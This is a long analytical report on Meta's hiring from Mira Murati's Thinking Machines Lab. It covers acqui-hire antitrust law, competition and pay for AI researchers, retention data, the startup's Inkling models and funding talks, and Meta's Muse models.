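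A $12 billion purchase of Thinking Machines Lab would have been about 90 times the threshold. The filing fee would be $2.46 million on the 2026 scale.

The act applies to anyone who acquires "voting securities or assets", in the words that FTC staff quote from it. Much of the argument about acqui-hires comes from what that phrase leaves out:

- **Employees.** Hiring is not an acquisition of assets, even when the employees are the company's most important people. A $1 billion pay package is more than seven times the threshold, but Meta would not have had to report it.
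- **Non-exclusive licenses.** The FTC office that runs the program has long taken the view that a license is not an asset if the owner stays free to license the same technology to others. The price makes no difference, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains.
- **Shares without votes.** Meta's 49% of Scale AI cost more than 100 times the threshold, so whether Meta had to report it depended largely on whether the shares carried votes.

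The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), known as Rule 801.90, requires regulators to disregard any device meant to avoid filing and to judge the substance of the deal. They have enforced it only occasionally. In 2016, for example, Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options on its medical equipment business, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares. Canon exercised the options only after the antitrust agencies had cleared the purchase. The agencies sued in 2019, and Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

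HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not normally apply to acqui-hires because they have none of the features of the cases the agencies have brought. In those cases, the buyer typically used a stand-in or paid nearly the full price before filing, and ownership later changed hands again. HSF Kramer's leading example of an acqui-hire is the chipmaker Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip designs and hired its founder and core engineers, but Groq stayed in business and could still license the designs to others.

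The argument is persuasive about past cases, but less so about the test that FTC staff proposed after the Canon case. Staff asked whether the parties benefit from a deal's structure because it avoids or delays the filing. If Nvidia chose a license mainly to close the deal without a review, the answer would seem to be yes. HSF Kramer finds this test too simple, though it accepts that some licenses are non-exclusive only in name, such as one from a company that dissolves soon after granting it.

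Rule 801.90 is of little use against Meta's hiring from Thinking Machines Lab. The rule requires a transaction to be judged by its substance rather than its form, and there is no known transaction between the two companies.

### What antitrust officials said in 2026

A company that has no duty to file can still face an investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reported that on January 15, 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the agency can examine a deal in which a company hires all of a startup's employees, even if nobody filed. He warned companies against "creative deal structures". The next day the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg Television that the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires to make sure they were not attempts to get around its merger reviews. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a law firm's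 briefing, suggested that Ferguson was watching the AI industry in particular. It added that big technology firms increasingly use acqui-hires to get scarce AI researchers, especially deals that combine hiring a team with a license, access to data or another side agreement.

In March, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Reuters that attempts to sidestep scrutiny through tactics such as acqui-hires were a "red flag" (Godoy, 2026, *Acquihires, often used by Big Tech, are a ‘red flag’*).

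Officials had by then looked into several of these deals. The table combines the senators' February list with later news about Groq.

| Startup | Buyer and date | Reported payment | Known federal inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | FTC investigation |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Not listed | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Not listed | Justice Department investigation |
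| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | None listed |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | None listed |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Justice Department investigation |

The Groq investigation is the most recent. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) cites a September New York Times report that the department opened the investigation soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, while the senators and HSF Kramer put it at $20 billion.

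None of these deals had been undone by January 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A court would probably struggle to undo one, because a judge can order a company to sell a subsidiary or give up a license but cannot order researchers back to their old jobs.

These officials were all talking about companies that pay a startup and hire its team as a group. Meta hired seven of the 42 people on Murati's founding team over about six months, apparently without paying the startup. Meador's example was a company that hires everyone, so the Thinking Machines hires would be a weak test case even for an official who shared his concerns.

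### The Instagram and WhatsApp case

While Zuckerberg was trying to buy AI companies, Meta was in court over its earlier purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying them. The trial took place in April and May 2025, when Zuckerberg most likely approached Murati, and the judge had not ruled when she refused.

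Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. He found that the FTC had not proved that personal social networking was a separate market, or that Meta currently had monopoly power in it (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*). He counted YouTube and TikTok as competitors (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*).

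The FTC gave notice of its appeal on January 20, 2026. In May it argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial, Law360 reported. Meta answered in August that friends' posts now made up less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pressing the appeal in early October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

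Zuckerberg turned to Murati's employees because she would not sell. The reporting on the approach offers no evidence that Meta hired them because it feared another antitrust fight, and the timing suggests otherwise. Zuckerberg discussed three outright purchases at about the time of the trial and agreed to invest in Scale AI soon after it ended.

### Free movement or closer scrutiny

The argument for allowing such hires is that they benefit workers. In Diodes v. Franzen, a 1968 decision quoted by Trellis, a California court put an employee's interest in moving to a better job above employers' competitive interests, as long as nobody broke the law in the process. Murati's company depended on this principle, since more than 20 of her colleagues had followed her out of OpenAI. A rule strict enough to stop Meta from hiring her researchers would probably have kept them from joining her in the first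 place. Competition for staff also raises pay, although the people who benefited in this case were already rich.

In a broader defense of acqui-hires, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the Groq deal was an example of a system that promotes innovation and rewards entrepreneurs. This is plausible, because people will more readily start and fund companies if they expect a large buyer to pay for the result, but the benefit depends on someone paying the startup.

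Warren and colleagues argue that if the largest companies can hire away the leaders of any promising rival, the industry will consolidate, prices may rise and innovation may slow. In a later letter to Nvidia, quoted by HSF Kramer, Warren and Blumenthal added that a non-exclusive license loses much of its value to other companies once the engineers who would have improved the technology have left. This is their best point, since it explains how a startup can keep all its code and still stop being much of a competitor.

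The senators asked the agencies to scrutinize acqui-hires and to block or reverse any that break the law, but their proposals would barely affect direct hiring. If the agencies did as asked and left ordinary recruitment alone, a large company would have more reason to skip the deal with the startup and approach its staff one at a time. Investors and the employees who stayed behind would then lose the payment that an acqui-hire usually brings. Extending merger review to recruitment would remove the incentive to avoid a deal, but a researcher might then need the government's permission to change jobs.

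## The wider competition for AI researchers

In April 2026 The Next Web described Meta's hires from Thinking Machines Lab as part of a war for talent among all the leading AI labs. It called the market "zero-sum", meaning every lab's gain is another's loss, and wrote that the price of moving a researcher had risen from millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Researchers were certainly moving between all the big labs by then, but the evidence that the market was zero-sum or that the price had risen that much is weaker.

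### Meta's recruiting from OpenAI and Anthropic

By August 1, 2025, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10 of them, according to Jin and Hagey. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, four signed on the same Friday in June: Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team. A month later Zuckerberg made Zhao chief scientist of the new superintelligence team.

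Meta hired roughly one in ten of the OpenAI staff it contacted, but none of the dozen or more people it had approached at Murati's startup. These numbers are too small to show that Murati's staff were unusually loyal to her. If 13 people each had a 10% chance of saying yes, all 13 would refuse about a quarter of the time (0.9 to the 13th power is 0.25). Colleagues also talk to each other and often decide together, which makes a unanimous refusal even more likely.

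Meta hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had both previously worked at Meta for years. Jin and Hagey attribute the low number to close ties among Anthropic's staff. All seven co-founders were still there, and many of them had met the chief executive, Dario Amodei, through effective altruism, a movement that took an early interest in the dangers of AI. But Jin and Hagey do not say how many Anthropic employees Meta contacted, so Zuckerberg may have asked fewer people there. At Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever protected his team by hiring little-known researchers and discouraging them from naming the company on LinkedIn.

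The best-known package that a researcher accepted went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral program at the University of Washington and co-founded Vercept, a startup with about ten employees and $16.5 million in funding. The New York Times reported that he turned down about $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg and then accepted $250 million over four years.

Most candidates were probably offered much less. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who had spoken to several people Zuckerberg tried to recruit, said the offers started at $2 million a year (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*). He later wrote that people at big labs were getting cash offers of more than $10 million a year.

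### Altman's claims and Meta's replies

Sam Altman said rivals had offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A signing bonus is a payment for joining, so this is a much stronger claim than a $100 million package spread over four years. Andrew Bosworth called Altman dishonest, mainly objecting to the suggestion that everyone Meta wanted was getting such an offer.

Both men could have been partly right. Deitke's deal could reportedly pay up to $100 million in its first year, so some offers were that large, though probably as a mix of bonus and stock. They were also rare, if Das's $2 million floor is correct.

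Altman also said that Meta "had to go quite far down their list". Most of the people Meta contacted at OpenAI did not join, which partly supports him. However, Meta did hire the leader of an OpenAI research team and a scientist it thought good enough to lead its own. Bosworth's reply addressed the bonuses but not the list. Altman was talking about OpenAI's staff, so Meta's five hires from Murati's founding team do not bear on his claim, although The Next Web argues that they contradict it.

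Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, compared Meta's recruiting to a break-in at his home. Within a year OpenAI had hired five members of Murati's founding team and early staff.

### Where the retention figures come from

The Next Web reports that OpenAI "retains 67% of its researchers" and Google DeepMind 78%. Both figures come from a talent report that the venture capital firm SignalFire published on May 20, 2025, and they cover all kinds of employees, not just researchers.

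SignalFire counted how many of each company's hires were still there after two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives their hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. The third column below converts each figure into a constant yearly rate of departures.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
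| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta, whole company | 64% | 20% |

The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. It could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company, so the 64% figure includes salespeople and recruiters. Meta's mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023 probably lowered that figure.

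SignalFire does not give the number of people behind each percentage, and Anthropic was a small company in those years. If it hired 150 people in the period, three more departures would have brought it level with DeepMind. Small numbers are less likely to explain OpenAI's lower figure.

The last people in the sample completed their second year in early 2025, before Llama 4 came out and Zuckerberg started calling researchers, so the figures don't measure the effect of his campaign. Fortune (2025) made the figures sound more recent by describing the sample as employees "hired over the last two years".

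SignalFire (2026), published in June, gives no new retention rates for individual labs. It reports that recruiting and other human resources staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six frontier labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies, and cites aggressive poaching as one reason the labs need so many support staff. The same month, Gergely (2026) wrote in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* that SignalFire's data still put Anthropic first.

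### Movement between the labs in 2026

An analysis by the British firm Zeki Data is a better guide to 2026. Nolan (2026) reported it in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. It compared how many people each company hired with how many left.

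DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

These ratios partly measure growth, because a company that is expanding quickly hires many people for each one it loses. Zeki puts the average yearly growth of research and engineering staff since 2022 at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. If both kept to that pace in 2025, a group of 1,000 at the start of the year would have changed like this:

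| | Hired | Left | Staff at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,176 | 206 | 1,970 |
| Anthropic | 1,592 | 72 | 2,520 |

By this rough estimate, OpenAI lost people at nearly three times Anthropic's rate, a smaller gap than the ratios of 5.7 and 22 suggest.

All four companies hired more people than they lost, so they must have recruited from universities, startups and other companies as well as from each other. The market as a whole is therefore not zero-sum, though it may be close to that for the most experienced researchers, whose numbers grow slowly.

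Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (August 2025) cited SignalFire data in which two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left.

Several of the best-known moves of 2026 did not involve Meta. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May. In June, Google lost two researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with three colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

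Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan much the same reasons that people had given for leaving Murati's startup, including large cash offers and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Some also disliked tighter rules on publishing research. DeepMind, which is based in London, enforces noncompetes of six to twelve months while paying the departing employee's full salary, according to The Next Web. Murati did not have that defense in California.

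The labs were also competing for non-researchers. Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported on April 11 that Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan were moving to Meta. All three had worked on OpenAI's effort to obtain hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data center capacity. Hoeschele had played a critical role in Stargate, OpenAI's main data center program.

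By April 2026 the competition had widened to include more companies and more kinds of staff, but it is less clear that pay was still rising. The Next Web's main evidence is the $1.5 billion package that Andrew Tulloch had turned down. The largest well-documented packages that people accepted, Deitke's and Ruoming Pang's, both date from the summer of 2025. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by 凤凰网科技, treated Tulloch's move to Meta that October as the end of the summer's hiring frenzy. The members of Murati's founding team who followed him may have been more like ordinary job changers, particularly those returning to a former employer.

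### Why labs pay a few researchers so much

Very few people have led the training of a large model. Industry insiders told Goldman that fewer than 1,000 research scientists in the world were qualified to build the most advanced language models. That figure is an estimate, but the skill is hard to acquire. Methods that work in a small test can fail on thousands of chips, and people learn to deal with this mainly by working on large training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

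The shortage does not extend to beginners. SignalFire (2026) found that the big technology companies were hiring roughly 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019.

These researchers also decide how to use expensive equipment. If a team trains its models on $10 billion worth of chips and buildings that will be obsolete in five years, they lose about $167 million in value each month, whether or not the month's work succeeds. Someone who recognizes a failing run a month early saves that amount, which is more than two and a half years of Deitke's average pay. A lab may also gain from releasing its model a month sooner, while customers are still choosing between rivals.

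Meta's actual spending is far larger. In October 2026 it expected capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, here mostly data centers and computing equipment. Meta also includes the principal it repays on certain leases (Meta, 2026). At the midpoint of $140 billion, Meta would spend about $384 million a day, or $16 million an hour.

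| Pay package | Average cost per year | Share of $140 billion | Time Meta takes to spend as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deitke's $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | 0.045% | 4 hours |
| $1 billion over six years, as reported for Tulloch's first offer | $167 million | 0.12% | 10 hours |
| 100 people on Deitke's terms | $6.25 billion | 4.5% | 16 days |

If Deitke made all of this equipment even 0.05% more productive, he would more than cover his pay. But he can affect only part of it, because Meta also uses its data centers to run its apps and choose advertisements. Meta should also pay him $62.5 million a year only if he is worth the extra money compared with the person it could have hired for $2 million, and the size of its data centers doesn't show whether he is. Meta's big budget means that it can afford such pay and that the pay could be worthwhile, but a company with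 this much money can also overpay for a long time without noticing.

The total is large enough that Meta warned shareholders about it in October 2025, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The Next Web judged that Meta could afford it, citing 2025 free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for capital projects, of $43.6 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion, according to Gerut. Paying researchers in stock saves cash but dilutes the other shareholders.

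Scarcity gives researchers leverage over their employers as well as high pay. In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) describe a small group at OpenAI and other labs who openly challenge executives and influence company policy. Fried and Mills write that any deal the labs make with the government or with each other will also need these scientists' support.

### Doubts about star hires

Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told Goldman in June 2025 that huge salaries "will not stick if the company feels unstable". He argued that prestige builds on itself, because the best people want to work where the best people already are, and he doubted that Meta had leaders who could turn research into products. That doubt now looks too pessimistic, since Meta released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls its first frontier model, in October 2026. His warning about retention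 has held up better in Tulloch's case. Tulloch, the person at the startup whom Zuckerberg pursued hardest, stayed for about 11 months.

Das thought that researchers were more "mercenary" than they admitted and would move for the right price, although many already had too much money to be persuaded by more. Some left for reasons unrelated to pay. 凤凰网科技 reported that an Anthropic researcher quit in the same week that Tulloch resigned, out of fear that the labs were racing to build something they could not control.

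Expensive recruits can also upset existing staff. Meta had laid off about 3,600 employees in early 2025, and one AI researcher told Goldman that people no longer trusted the company. That October it cut about 600 more jobs in its research lab and AI infrastructure groups. Yann LeCun left the next month, after Meta asked him to report to Alexandr Wang, whom he called "young and inexperienced". LeCun then raised $1 billion for a startup, AMI Labs, and recruited its founding team almost entirely from Meta's AI research organization, according to The Next Web.

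Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not contacted, according to OODA Loop. If Meta offered $50 million a year to five of a lab's 50 equally good researchers, matching those offers would cost the lab $250 million a year and give the other 45 a reason to complain or seek offers of their own. Paying all 50 the same would cost $2.5 billion a year. If the lab matched none of the offers, it would lose at most five people.

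Amodei said his staff were staying anyway, and Zeki's figures for 2025 support this. But Anthropic was already worth $170 billion and growing quickly, so its employees had good financial reasons to turn Meta down. Murati could make the same argument about fairness, but by January 2026 investors were hesitating over her next funding round, and her staff had less reason to expect their shares to make up the difference.

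## What each company gained and lost by late 2026

Murati was hiring from Meta while it hired members of her founding team. In April 2026 TechCrunch reviewed LinkedIn profiles and found that the startup had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer, according to 4o4 AI. The best known is Soumith Chintala, who spent 11 years at Meta and replaced Barret Zoph as chief technology officer. 4o4 AI also lists Piotr Dollár, who co-authored Segment Anything, Meta's software for picking out objects in images. Weiyao Wang, who had worked on the related project SAM3D, joined in April after eight years at Meta.

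Other recruits included Neal Wu, a founding member of the coding company Cognition; Erik Wijmans, who came from Apple; and Liliang Ren, who had spent two and a half years training models at Microsoft.

### How much the LinkedIn review shows

TechCrunch found that the startup hired more people from Meta than from any other single source, which could be true even if most of its recruits came from elsewhere. For example, Meta would be the largest source if the startup had hired 100 people, with 15 from Meta and no more than 14 from any other source. Meta also employs many more people than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a startup that recruited evenly across the industry would still hire more people from Meta than from either of them.

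The review also has the same weaknesses as SignalFire's LinkedIn data, and the count depends on which earlier job a reporter uses. Jeffrey Tao, for example, worked at Waymo, Windsurf and OpenAI before joining the startup, according to 4o4 AI, so he could count as a recruit from any of them.

A profile also doesn't show why someone moved. Some of these recruits may have needed work after Meta's layoffs in October 2025. Hiring them would still help Murati, but it would not mean she had outbid Zuckerberg for them.

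The hiring counts for Meta and Murati don't show who came out ahead, because they cover different groups. Business Insider counted seven Meta hires, all members of the startup's founding team, whereas TechCrunch looked at Murati's recruits of every rank.

The startup grew from about 50 employees in August 2025 to around 140 in April 2026 and more than 150 in May. Since some of the founding team had left, Murati must have hired more than 100 people in about nine months, so at least two thirds of her staff in May had been there for less than a year. If they had ordinary one-year vesting cliffs, the first of them could leave with some equity from late summer 2026, and many more could do so in 2027.

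### Computing deals with Nvidia and Google

Small labs had trouble getting enough chips, and researchers gave this as one reason for leaving them. Murati made two deals in the spring of 2026 that should help. On March 10, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, starting in early 2027. Nvidia also made a "significant investment" of undisclosed size in the startup, according to the announcement.

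A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Equipment that draws a gigawatt nonstop for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $526 million, more than a quarter of the startup's seed round. The chips and buildings would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the startup will presumably have to rent most of the equipment, add it in stages or raise far more money.

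Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) contrasted the agreement with the departures of the previous months and noted that the startup had said little about when it would release a frontier model. Nvidia invested after Zoph and Metz had left, which is some evidence that the startup could still raise money despite losing three co-founders. But Nvidia was already a shareholder and stood to sell the startup a large number of chips, so it had more reasons to invest than an ordinary backer.

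In April the startup signed a cloud computing deal with Google that 4o4 AI describes as worth multiple billions of dollars. The deal gives it access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which were already available and can probably serve it for much of the wait for Vera Rubin. Even at $2 billion, the least that description allows, the contract would equal the whole seed round. The startup would normally pay that over several years, but the size of the commitment still explains why Murati needed more money soon.

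### The Inkling models

The startup released Inkling, its first production language model, on July 15, 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, or weights, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 41 billion of them on each piece of text. It accepts text, images and audio, and anyone can download its weights.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, combines the results of several tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Inkling scored 41, the highest of any American model with downloadable weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reported that a version with less than a third of the parameters scored 40. The startup produced both models within about six months of losing its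 chief technology officer.

Inkling did not put the startup level with the leading labs. The startup said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and recommended it as a base for customization. Fortune's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026) presents it as a challenge to China's lead in freely available AI. The developer Simon Willison thought it looked competitive with Chinese open models and welcomed another American option alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4.

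Giving away a model can make commercial sense if customers then pay to adapt it on Tinker. There is some demand for this. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) cites complaints by Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, that closed models cost too much and offer too little clarity about intellectual property. The plan's weakness is that customers with their own engineers can download Inkling and fine-tune it on someone else's machines.

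Axios also cautioned that later models might not be open. On November 5 the startup released Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker, and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had checked the model's safety.

Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the Intelligence Index. That score is not comparable with Inkling's 41, because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index in October. The startup's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model far surpasses the old ones on the same version.

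In that announcement, the startup also compared its model's performance on coding and research tasks with that of three Chinese models and Muse Spark Open, a Meta model with downloadable weights.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark Open | Best of the Chinese models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCode v2.0 | 25.4% | 7.6% | 28.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.1% | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 (Hard) | 86.3% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
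| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 81.6% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| Terminal Bench Science v0.1 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 12.9% |

Murati's model scored higher than Meta's and lower than a Chinese model on all five tests. The startup chose the tests and the competitors, and the Meta model it chose, Muse Spark Open, was not Meta's best by then. Some of the gaps are also tiny. SWE-bench Pro v2 (Hard) has 51 tasks, so scores of 86.3% and 82.4% differ by just two tasks. The gap on FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, is much harder to dismiss.

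The startup followed this on November 20 with Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Most language models run text through each of their layers once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times, for a total of 48 passes. Repeating layers adds computation per word without increasing the storage the model needs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it beats every other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on two tests, including DeepSWE, where it scored 48.2%.

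Inkling 2 Mini's independent results are good for its size. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it a score of 20 on the new index, the same as the Chinese model Qwen3.8 27B.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | $0.59 | 9.0 minutes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | $3.53 | 38.2 minutes |
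| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | 28 | $0.15 | not listed |

GPT-6 Luna scores higher than Inkling 2 Mini for about a quarter of the price, so it is the better choice for a customer who only wants cheap answers. Inkling 2 Mini makes more sense for someone who wants to change the model or keep data on their own computer.

The startup had also lost its place as the maker of the best American open model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, that Amazon's Ergo held that position and was about six months behind the best closed models. He put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind them.

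### Talks at $40 billion

Murati had been trying to raise a second funding round since at least the autumn of 2025. The valuation under discussion fell over the following year but stayed far above that of the seed round.

| Date | Valuation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | $12 billion, including the new cash | Completed |
| November 2025 | Up to $60 billion | Not finalized |
| January 2026 | $50 billion | In doubt after the departures |
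| September 2026 | At least $40 billion, before the new cash | Still in preparation in early November |

The $60 billion figure comes from PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, and The Decoder reported the doubts in January. Losing Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz probably hurt the company, but the $20 billion drop may not show how much. A valuation in unfinished talks may only be what the company hopes to get, and no investor is known to have agreed to invest on the $60 billion terms.

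The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* broke the news of the September talks. It first reported that the startup wanted at least $1 billion and that Accel, an existing investor, might lead the round. It later changed the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that most other outlets had already repeated the lower number and did not correct it.

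On the revised terms, the new money would buy between 11% and 13% of the company:

- $5 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $5 billion) = 11.1%
- $6 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $6 billion) = 13.0%

A price of $40 billion would be a big gain for people who had joined the startup recently. If a recruit from Meta had received 0.05% of the company in April, when it was still officially worth $12 billion, the stake would have been worth $6 million on paper then and $20 million at the new price. Anyone who had left early and given up unvested shares would have lost more than three times what those shares seemed to be worth at the time.

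The $40 billion figure warrants caution. Dina reports that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. The firm led the seed round, so a higher price makes its earlier decision look better. Accel and Nvidia also already own shares and would be raising the value of their holdings, although they would be paying billions of dollars to do it.

The startup would spend much of the money it raised on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invested $3 billion in a $6 billion round and the startup spent that $3 billion on Nvidia's systems, Nvidia would get its cash back as sales and keep about 6.5% of the company. Nvidia would still have to pay to make the chips, but it could accept a higher valuation than an investor with nothing to sell to the startup.

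No outlet appears to have reported that the round had closed by early December 2026. On November 6, the Russian business news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) still described the startup as preparing to raise $5 billion. The last valuation the startup itself has announced remains $12 billion.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta needed a successor to Llama 4 when Zuckerberg began recruiting in 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. daily.dev's *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders* reports that Muse Spark was closed, unlike the Llama models. So for a few months, Murati's startup gave away its best model while Meta kept its own closed.

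On September 8 Meta launched a family of open models and Muse, an AI assistant that can carry out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Accounts are much easier to gain than regular users, especially for a company that can promote a new product inside Facebook and Instagram.

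Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, and a low-cost model called Muse Ember by November 9. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder, but not the Full version, and published its score in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*. Its page on Claude Fable 5.2 gives the score for Anthropic's best public model. The table compares these models with the startup's November models, all scored on the Intelligence Index as it stood that month.

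| Model | Company | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 20 |

GPT-6 Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The company's best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second only to Anthropic's on the index.

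Meta was therefore ahead of Murati's startup but still far behind the leader. Muse Wonder scores 13 points more than Inkling 2 Small and 21 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder Full may be closer to the top, and Meta claimed state-of-the-art results for its new models on agent tasks, which may not show up in a general score. Muse Ember also looks like good engineering, since it scores only eight points less than Muse Wonder at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

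Thirteen points is also a modest lead given the difference in resources. At its expected rate of capital spending for 2026, Meta would spend $2 billion, the size of the startup's entire seed round, in a little over five days.

### What the startup's engineers contributed

It is hard to tell how much the people Meta hired from Thinking Machines contributed to its progress. Tulloch worked in TBD Lab and Joshua Gross leads engineering teams. For the others, public sources give only their specialties, such as inference for Yinghai Lu, and not what they built at Meta.

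Training and testing a large model usually takes months, so a new hire who joined a few weeks before a release is unlikely to have shaped it much.

| Recruit | Joined Meta | Time before Muse Spark | Time before the Muse assistant | Time before Muse Wonder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulloch | October 2025 | About 6 months | About 11 months | Had resigned by then |
| Gibson and Shpak | By late February 2026 | At least 5 weeks | At least 6 months | At least 7 months |
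| Gross | March 2026 | 1 to 5 weeks | 5 to 6 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Metz | Late August 2026 | Not yet at Meta | About 2 weeks | About 7 weeks |

Tulloch is the only hire who clearly had time to influence Muse Spark. The engineers who joined in early 2026 could have contributed substantially to the autumn releases. Infrastructure and inference specialists work toward low costs like Muse Ember's, but Meta had other people with those skills, and nothing public connects Lu or his former colleagues to that model.

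Giving any of them credit is difficult because, between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder, Meta also changed the division's leader, reorganized its teams, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, and spent enormous sums on data centers. A person who keeps thousands of chips running may save months of work, but the finished model reflects that work together with everybody else's. To measure one person's contribution, an outsider would have to know how the same training run would have gone without them.

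The effect on the startup is just as hard to measure. It released four models from July to November, so the departures did not stop its work. It might have released better ones, or released them sooner, if Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had stayed.

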